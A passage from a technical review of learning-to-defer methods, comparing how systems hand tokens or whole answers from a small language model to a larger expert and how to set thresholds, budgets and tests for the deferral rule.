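| CITER | 46.81 | 1.34 |
| RelayLLM, simple reward | 49.30 | 0.43 |
| RelayLLM, group-based reward | 49.52 | 1.07 |
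| Large model | 54.12 | 100 |

When Huang and colleagues blocked all of RelayLLM's requests for help, the average for the group-based version dropped to about 44.2 percent, almost the same as with reinforcement learning alone. The expert's tokens, rather than the extra training, therefore account for more than 5 points of the gain, which is good evidence that a few well-placed tokens can change the rest of an answer. RelayLLM's lead over CITER is harder to interpret because RelayLLM retrains the small model as well as the deferral decision.

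The paper also claims a 98.2 percent reduction in cost compared with a router that assigns whole questions at random. Such a router would have to send about 60 percent of the questions to the large model to match RelayLLM's accuracy, and RelayLLM's 1.07 percent is 98.2 percent less than that. The comparison counts only the tokens that the large model writes, not the text it processes at each request.

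Letting the model choose n, the number of tokens to request, reduced token use but didn't improve accuracy. A version that always requested 100 tokens scored 49.56 percent with a 2.87 percent share for the large model. Always requesting 500 gave 51.17 percent with a 5.37 percent share, so an operator who values accuracy highly might prefer longer requests.

### Spending a budget over a long task

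Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, apply the same reasoning to agents that take around 20 steps to finish a task. At every step, a router chooses between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much per token. The objective is to maximise

E[success − λ × total cost],

where success is 1 or 0 and λ converts money into units of success. Alternatively, the operator can set a fixed budget for each task and maximise success within it. The best choice then depends on the money left as well as the history, so the value function in the recursion would need the remaining budget as a second input.

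Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails on this problem because, when every attempt in a group is unsuccessful, the cheapest failure gets the highest reward, and the router gradually learns to always use the small model. Zhang and colleagues address this with BoPO. They first run every training task five times with each model to find the hard tasks, on which the small model is unreliable but the large one can succeed. For each hard task, they try 20 mixtures of the two models and save the cheapest successful run as an example. The router learns from these examples and then trains with reinforcement learning, in which a run counts as an improvement only if it beats both the group's average and the saved example. Success on a hard task earns an extra reward of 0.5.

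Zhang and colleagues tested the routers on household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld) and tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld). The table shows success rates in percent for ALFWorld and AppWorld, and average progress scores for SciWorld, with at most 5 or 15 calls to the large model.

| Method | ALFWorld, 5 | ALFWorld, 15 | SciWorld, 5 | SciWorld, 15 | AppWorld, 5 | AppWorld, 15 |
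|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Large model until the calls run out | 49.5 | 54.5 | 44.7 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| BoPO, low λ | 48.0 | 60.0 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| BoPO, high λ | 54.2 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| Large model only, no limit | 63.5 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

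Using the large model first requires no training and does surprisingly well. On AppWorld with 15 calls, it scored only 1 point below the best trained router, a difference of fewer than two of the 168 test tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that getting the early steps right is often decisive. On SciWorld, however, five early calls to the large model raised the score by only 1.2 points, while the best router gained 6.9 points with the same number of calls.

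When the budget was tight, the choice of λ mattered more than the training method. With five calls, BoPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 2 points on each benchmark if λ was high, but did worse if λ was low. With 15 calls, the low value was better on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a router trained with one fixed λ doesn't adapt properly to different budgets, even though its prompt includes the number of calls remaining.

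### Noise, training cost and lost guarantees

The reward for a finished answer is weak evidence about any one decision. Suppose writing "strike" instead of "crack" lowers the chance of an acceptable answer from 0.70 to 0.65. Measuring that difference with a standard error half its size would take about 700 completions from each word. Du and colleagues used more than 28,000 completions to measure the average effect of a single token from their smallest model, and still couldn't distinguish it from zero. Training can pool evidence from similar contexts, but when the effect is this small, a label based on one completion, as in CITER, is close to random.

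The methods also need a reliable check of the final result. Maths problems and simulated tasks have one, but news summaries have only imperfect scores like ROUGE-1. Without a good check, the system could learn to defer wherever doing so raises the score, even if the output is no better.

Collecting the experience takes a lot of computation. On ALFWorld's 2,420 training tasks, Zhang and colleagues' search for hard tasks alone takes 24,200 complete runs. RelayLLM needs the large model throughout reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues did not filter out questions that the large model usually fails on, the large model's share of tokens tripled and accuracy fell slightly. The trained behaviour also depends on the expert. Replacing Qwen3-8B with a larger model after training slightly reduced accuracy, so an operator who upgrades the expert may have to train again.

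None of these methods has a consistency guarantee like the one for the token-level surrogate. That guarantee has limited value, since in the five-token example it leads to a rule that keeps the first token. Reinforcement learning optimizes a better objective, but training may not find the best rule for it, as the drift towards always using the small model shows.

A possible compromise is to keep the surrogate but replace its one-position losses with long-run costs. At the first token of the example, the best score would change from log(0.20/0.30), or −0.41, to log(0.44/0.30), or 0.38, and the system would defer. If the later decisions are fixed and the costs have upper limits, the same consistency argument applies. In practice, the costs would be estimates and would change whenever training changed the later decisions. The system would therefore have to be trained backwards from the last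 position, or in repeated rounds, as CITER is.

Running one completion for each choice at every position would suit short outputs best, because it takes about 380 tokens for a 20-token summary but about a million for a 1,000-token answer. The system could skip positions where both models write the same token, since the future costs are then equal. At the 10.8 percent rate of disagreement in R2R's training data, the longer answer would still need roughly 100,000 tokens to get a single noisy estimate at each remaining position.

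## Setting the threshold and testing the rejector

A trained rejector gives each decision a score, and the system defers when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. In token-level deferral, the score at position j is r_j. Lowering the threshold sends more tokens to the expert, and each threshold gives one point on the deferral curve. A threshold of zero gives the deferral rule that the rejector was trained for.

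Changing the threshold also changes the generated text. Suppose the rejector scores every position while the predictor generates all the text, and a tenth of the scores are above 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 won't necessarily defer a tenth of the tokens, because each expert token changes the text from which all later scores are computed. The tester therefore has to regenerate the outputs at every threshold. When the threshold is far from zero, the mixture of predictor and expert text may also differ a lot from the rejector's training data.

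### One threshold for many handover points

A one-time rejector picks the handover point with the highest score, so it has no single score to compare with a threshold. Rayan and Tewari therefore draw its deferral curve with a modified rule. If the score for never deferring, g_{L+1}, exceeds the threshold, the predictor writes the whole output. Otherwise, the system uses the point with the highest score.

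Suppose a rejector has learned the target probabilities from the earlier example: 0.42 for point 6, 0.33 for point 11 and 0.17 for never deferring. At a threshold of 0.10, the predictor writes all 20 tokens. At 0.20, the expert writes the last 15. No threshold selects point 11, so if every article had these probabilities, the system could average ten expert tokens per article only by deferring on some of them.

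Measuring the curve takes little compute under this rule, because each article has only one possible handover and needs at most one expert completion. But the rule leaves part of the curve undefined. If an article's best point is 11, the expert writes at most ten of its tokens, however high the threshold, while AUDC covers the whole range up to 20. Rayan and Tewari don't explain how they fill in the rest. Extending the curve with a flat line would give a different area from joining it to the expert's loss.

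Thresholding g_{L+1} is also unreliable if it is a raw score. Cross-entropy training depends only on the differences between an article's scores, so adding 3 to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the best point, but it can push g_{L+1} over the threshold. A tester can avoid this by thresholding the probability of never deferring, or the gap between g_{L+1} and the best other score.

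### When a threshold can't absorb a new price

Suppose a token-level rejector was trained only on the two models' errors, as in the news-summary experiment, and the expert's provider then adds a charge equivalent to a loss of 0.10 per token. At position A, the predictor's expected loss is 0.90 and the expert's is 0.45, so deferring reduces the loss by 0.45, well above the charge. At position B, the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.02, so deferring reduces the loss by only 0.08, which is less than the charge.

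The rejector's score depends on the ratio of the two losses, which is 2 at A and 5 at B, so any threshold that defers A also defers B.

If A and B are equally common, this mistake has little effect. Deferring both has a total cost of 0.67 per pair, compared with 0.65 for deferring only A. But easy positions usually far outnumber hard ones. With thirty positions like B for every A, the total cost is 3.55 for deferring only A, 4.15 for deferring everything and 3.90 for deferring nothing. The best available threshold then defers nothing, although deferring only A would reduce the total by 0.35.

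The next table shows the scores before and after retraining with the price included in the deferral cost. It adds a third position, C, where both models usually fail.

| Position | Predictor's loss | Expert's loss | Reduction in loss | Score without a price | Score trained at a price of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.61 | −0.18 |
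| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

After retraining, only A has a positive score, which is correct. If the price later falls to 0.06, B becomes worth deferring and C doesn't, but the retrained rejector still ranks C above B. Training at one price makes the decisions correct at that price but doesn't ensure that the positions are ranked correctly for other prices.

A score that directly estimates the reduction in loss avoids this problem, because the operator can compare it with any price. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) trains such a score for whole deferral. The training target is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the predictor is right and 0 otherwise. Minimising the squared error trains the score to predict the average target, which is the expert's accuracy minus the predictor's. The system defers when this estimate exceeds the price.

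Estimating small differences takes a lot of data. If the losses at B are error rates and the two models' errors are independent, estimating the difference of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,100 similar positions. But mistakes in such close cases do little harm. Deferring at B when the price is 0.10 increases the sum of expected loss and deferral price by only 0.02.

The next table shows when moving the threshold is enough.

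| What changes | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| The price per token, with a score that estimates the reduction in loss | Move the threshold |
| The price per token, with a score based on the ratio of losses | Retrain with the new price, or estimate the two losses separately |
| A fixed charge for each one-time handover | Move the threshold for never deferring |
| The price per token in one-time deferral | Retrain, or estimate the output loss at each handover point |
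| The expert's accuracy | Collect new expert answers and estimate its losses again |

A fixed charge for deferring adds the same amount to the cost of every handover point and nothing to the cost of never deferring, so it affects whether to hand over but not where. A price per token affects both. In token-level deferral, moving the threshold when the price changes is only an approximation, even with the right kind of score, because the new price also changes the cost of repairing later mistakes.

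### Turning a budget into a price

An operator may have a limit on expert calls, such as 300 for every thousand articles, rather than a price per call. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that the best use of k reviews is to defer the k cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if no further review is expected to save anything. Each extra review is therefore expected to save no more than the one before it.

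Suppose the expert would reduce the loss on seven of ten articles by 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and would not reduce it on the other three. With a budget of three calls, the system should defer the first three articles. It would make the same decisions with unlimited calls at any price between 0.12 and 0.20 per call. With a budget of five calls, the equivalent price is between 0.05 and 0.08, so a tighter budget acts as a higher price.

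An operator can also use a limit on errors to decide when to defer. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) minimises cost + λ × (error − b), where b is the highest acceptable error rate and λ is the most worth paying to avoid an error. For a fixed λ, deferring is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of error by more than the expert's charge divided by λ. With a charge of $0.0012 and a λ of $0.006, the required reduction is 0.20, the same as in the newspaper example. If there are still too many errors, the operator raises λ, which lowers the required reduction.

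Picking the largest savings requires seeing all the cases first. When articles arrive one at a time, the system needs a threshold based on past articles, and it will exceed its budget if the new ones are harder. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adjusts its multipliers during training, raising one when use of the human expert exceeds an upper limit and another when use falls below a lower limit. An operator could adjust the price in the same way after deployment. With a limit of 20 percent of articles, an actual share of 26 percent and a step size of 0.5, the price would rise by 0.03.

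Yu and colleagues' proof assumes that deferring one case doesn't change the saving from deferring another. That is reasonable for separate articles but not for tokens in the same summary. If the expert writes "crack" as the fifteenth word, deferring the sixteenth may gain nothing more, so the positions with the largest individual savings may not be the best set to defer.

For one-time deferral, a budget should limit expert tokens rather than handovers. Suppose every article has the output losses from the earlier pricing example and the budget allows an average of five expert tokens per article. Handing over every article at point 16 gives a loss of 0.74. Handing over a third of them at point 6 and never deferring on the rest uses the same number of expert tokens and gives an average loss of 0.72.

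### Why a better error estimate can cost more

Comparing a score with a cost-based threshold works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that predictions given a 10 percent chance of error are wrong about 10 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter when some errors are far more costly than others. A fixed classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. They assign illustrative costs of 1 to a human review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. With a perfect reviewer, the system should defer a "safe" prediction if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, and a "warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33 percent.

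An error estimator was trained on six groups of signals, including the classifier's confidence and the disagreement between several models. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, it ranked the incorrect one as riskier 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent for confidence alone. But the system using the estimator cost 0.567 per day, while a simple confidence rule cost 0.416. The estimator sent 44 percent of days to the reviewer, and the confidence rule sent 31 percent. Even excluding review costs, the estimator system's errors cost slightly more.

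The likely reason is that the system had to identify a 1 percent risk after training on only 1,195 examples, of which about 98 were errors. A small mistake in such a low estimate can change the decision for many days, even if the overall ranking is good. The learned estimator beat the confidence rule with six of twelve other classifiers, so neither was generally better. A tester should therefore measure both the total cost at the chosen threshold and how well the rejector ranks errors.

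### The main comparison

Rayan and Tewari compare whole, one-time and token-level deferral over five runs of 100 test cases each. The table gives the AUDC for the main methods, with standard deviations in brackets. "Confidence" means the softmax rule, which uses the probability of the predictor's chosen token. For the summaries, the last column shows how much of the gap between the random rejector and the optimal reference each method closes.

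| Method | Tours | Summaries | Share of the gap closed, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 306.12 (6.31) | 1433.55 (36.98) | 0 |
| Best whole-output rule | 287.01 (7.73) | 1427.27 (18.91) | 3 |
| One-time, confidence | 319.79 (14.53) | 1433.41 (26.82) | 0 |
| One-time, trained | 270.92 (10.67) | 1398.39 (22.84) | 16 |
| Token-level, confidence | – | 1354.78 (31.87) | 36 |
| Token-level, trained | – | 1323.92 (25.34) | 49 |
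| Optimal | 0 | 1212.00 (46.85) | 100 |

The gap on the summaries is 221.55. Thresholding the predictor's confidence at each token closes 78.77 of it, or about 36 percent, without any training, while the whole-output confidence rules close at most 3 percent. Training the token-level rejector closes a further 30.86, bringing the total to about 49 percent. Deferring by token instead of by whole output accounts for a little over two-thirds of this improvement, and training accounts for most of the rest.

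Training the rejector matters much more for one-time deferral, where the confidence rule does no better than random on either task. The whole advantage of one-time deferral therefore depends on the trained rejector.

The gains are small in absolute terms. Dividing each area by the number of tokens gives the average loss over all deferral budgets. On the summaries, token-level confidence lowers the average loss by about 3.9 ROUGE-1 points out of 100, and training lowers it by another 1.5. On the tours, the average excess over Gurobi's distance is 6.1 percent for the random rejector, 5.7 percent for the best whole-output rule and 5.4 percent for the trained one-time rejector.

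### How reliable the comparison is

The standard deviations in the table overlap for most neighbouring methods. The two token-level methods differ by 30.86, which is only about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are independent. But much of the variation probably comes from some sets of articles being harder than others for every method. Measuring each method's improvement over the random rejector removes some of that variation. The improvements are 7.63 percent (standard deviation 0.93) and 5.48 percent (standard deviation 0.97), a difference of about 3.6 standard errors, so the benefit of training is probably real. Rayan and Tewari don't say whether each run trained a new rejector, so the standard deviations may leave out the variation from training.

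The results for one-time confidence on the summaries are inconsistent. One-time confidence has a slightly lower average AUDC than the random rejector, but the paper reports an average improvement of −1.50 percent. Averaging the percentages from separate runs could explain only about a tenth of a percentage point of the difference, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs. This doesn't affect the token-level results, where the areas and percentages agree.

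The main weakness is that the test bears little resemblance to current uses of language models. T5-small and t5-base are small, old models, and the differences a rejector exploits may be much smaller when both models are good. An early mistake in a 20-token summary can cause few others, so the test may understate the value of preventing one. ROUGE-1 is also only a rough measure of a summary's quality.

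Counting tokens could even make the more expensive method look cheaper, because five separate expert tokens can cost more than a complete expert summary at the provider's prices used earlier. The comparison is good evidence that small deferrals can improve summaries for a given number of expert tokens, but almost no evidence that they save money or time.

### Checks before using a rejector

A tester can detect most of these problems by running the complete system on new cases and comparing it with simple alternatives. Some checks need both models' answers to the same cases, including cases the system wouldn't normally defer.

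| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the rejector with random deferral, an untrained confidence rule and each model alone | The trained curve is no lower than the confidence curve |
| Choose the threshold on validation data, then keep it fixed for the test | The system defers much more or less than planned |
| Group cases by predicted saving and measure the actual saving in each group | Cases with a predicted saving of 0.10 save only 0.02 |
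| Run both models on a sample of deferred cases | The expert's loss plus the query price is higher than the predictor's loss |
| Run both models on a sample of kept cases | Many large savings were available |
| Count how often the system uses each handover point | Nearly all handovers happen at the same point, or none happen |
| Plot loss against money and waiting time, including discarded drafts and switching | Using the expert alone is cheaper or faster at the same quality |
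| Test each type of input separately, including types absent from training | A good average hides one type on which deferral does harm |
| Repeat the training and compare methods on the same cases | The ranking changes from one run to the next |

Yu and colleagues prove that deferring a fixed set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. In their test, the break-even accuracy was 93.05 percent, so a reviewer who was right on 90 percent of the deferred cases would have lowered accuracy. If errors have unequal costs or querying the reviewer has a price, a tester needs to compare the total cost of deferring those cases with the total cost of keeping the model's answers.

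To judge whether a difference between two rejectors is real, the tester can draw many random samples from the test articles and recalculate the difference each time. Each sample should include both rejectors' results on the same articles, because otherwise variation in article difficulty will hide small gains.

Inputs unlike the training data need separate treatment. Yu and colleagues add a check that measures how far each case is from the training data. If the distance exceeds a limit, the check raises the estimated chance of error to at least one half. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case, so the system sent them all to the reviewer. This had the lowest cost at eight stations, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time. The check detected that the rivers were different but couldn't identify which days most needed a review.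 A news summariser used on court judgments could have the same problem, and deferring everything would be safe but expensive.

### When the expert changes

A threshold that works in testing can stop working if the expert gets better or worse. People get tired, and a provider can replace the model behind its service. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. A rejector trained on their average specificity would defer too little early in the morning and too much later.

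Their method gives the rejector information about the expert's recent performance. A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, takes as input each new case and whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. That feedback is available only for cases the system deferred. A simpler version uses a separate deferral score for each position in a work session, so it can learn that the expert usually gets worse after, say, the thirtieth image.

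Mou and colleagues tested both versions on sequences of 50 images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, accuracy rose from 90.38 percent with an ordinary rejector to 93.70 percent with the recurrent network and 93.83 percent with the simpler version. For the other two, the gains were between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points. The gains were similar with 200 real answers from each annotator instead of simulated ones, though the smallest could not be distinguished from zero.

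Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over time. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the recurrent network reached 93.34 percent for the first annotator. Feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added at most 0.58 points in the reported test. On chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gains there don't predict what a hospital would see.

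A system that stops deferring can't detect when the expert has recovered, so it should defer occasionally even when the current estimate is unfavourable. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) include this kind of exploration in a classifier whose set of available experts can change. At each step, the classifier usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but sometimes picks at random from all the available labels and experts. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was correct and what it cost.

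They prove that, under conditions on the model and the surrogate, the total excess loss grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. Halving the bound on the average excess loss therefore takes about eight times as many cases. A text generator couldn't use the method unchanged, because picking labels at random would mean writing random words, but it could choose at random between the predictor's token and the expert's.

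How Dang and colleagues scale costs also affects what the query price means. They divide the expert's cost by its largest possible value to keep it between 0 and 1, but leave the cost of a classifier error at 1. With a query price of 0.20 and an expert that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the expert's expected cost falls from 0.30 to 0.25. A case that the classifier has a 27 percent chance of getting wrong would then go to the expert, although the original costs favour leaving it with the classifier.

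Adding or replacing an expert is easier when the deferral rule doesn't need training. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. A separate calibration sample determines how large the sets must be to contain the right label at a chosen rate. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks an expert based on records of which labels each one tends to confuse. Adding an expert therefore requires only a record of its past answers. But the basic deferral rule ignores the cost of querying an expert, and with text it would often defer because the set contained harmless alternatives such as "company" and "operator".

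### When cases have to wait for the expert

If the expert is busy, each deferral makes other cases wait. The total cost in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes every period that a question spends in the expert's queue, as well as wrong answers and expert reviews. In the paper's setup, a language model answers each question, and the system either accepts the answer or queues the question for a human expert, who is always right.

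The best rule is to defer when the model's expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review charge plus the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. The accuracy required to accept an answer therefore changes with the number of questions waiting and the time left.

In the experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and each period of waiting 0.03. The expert finishes a question in 35 percent of periods. Without waiting costs, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75 percent. In the last period, counting the time needed to clear the queue, this threshold is 69 percent with an empty queue, 35 percent with four questions waiting and 9 percent with seven. When the queue is long, the system should therefore accept some answers that are probably wrong, because review and waiting together would cost more than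 the expected error.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, but it gets correct answers only for deferred questions, after the expert reviews them. If the model does well on the first few by chance, the system may start accepting all similar answers and never detect the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. This leads to more deferrals at first, but the queue still limits them.

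The tests used two sets of maths problems and one of medical questions, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as the models. Each model wrote 20 answers to every question, and the share that agreed served as its confidence. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 68 percent. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much excess cost as the best learning method. On the maths problems, where agreement was more informative, the same rule was competitive.

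The cost model omits the cost of generating 20 answers, which could exceed the saving from better deferral decisions. It also applies only to whole answers. With partial deferral, a person who finishes only the last part of an answer might become free sooner, so the handover point would affect waiting time as well as direct cost. Nobody seems to have tested this effect.

### When the rejector itself is uncertain

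A rejector can be wrong even when the expert and the price are stable, because it has learned from limited data. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the rejector instead of the classifier. The rejector can then output "keep", "defer", or both when the calibration data don't clearly support either choice. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks including image and hate speech classification. An earlier workshop version tested two responses to this uncertainty, abstention and consensus prediction, on a set of small photographs.

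When it is unclear whether to defer, an operator could withhold the answer or run both models and check whether they agree. Running both costs at least as much as deferring, so it makes sense only when an error would cause a large loss. Uncertainty about whether to defer doesn't always matter much. If the expert would reduce the loss by between 0.09 and 0.11 and the query price is 0.10, the wrong choice adds at most 0.01 to the total of loss and query price. If the range is from −0.30 to 0.50, running both models may be worth the price.

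The usual conformal guarantee holds on average over cases and requires new cases to resemble the calibration sample. Separate articles from the same newspaper may nearly meet this requirement, but tokens within one summary don't, because each deferral changes the text that follows. A calibration sample collected at one threshold may therefore not be representative at another. For generated text, it would be safer to calibrate on whole articles, with one deferral decision for each, and to recalibrate whenever the threshold or the expert changes.
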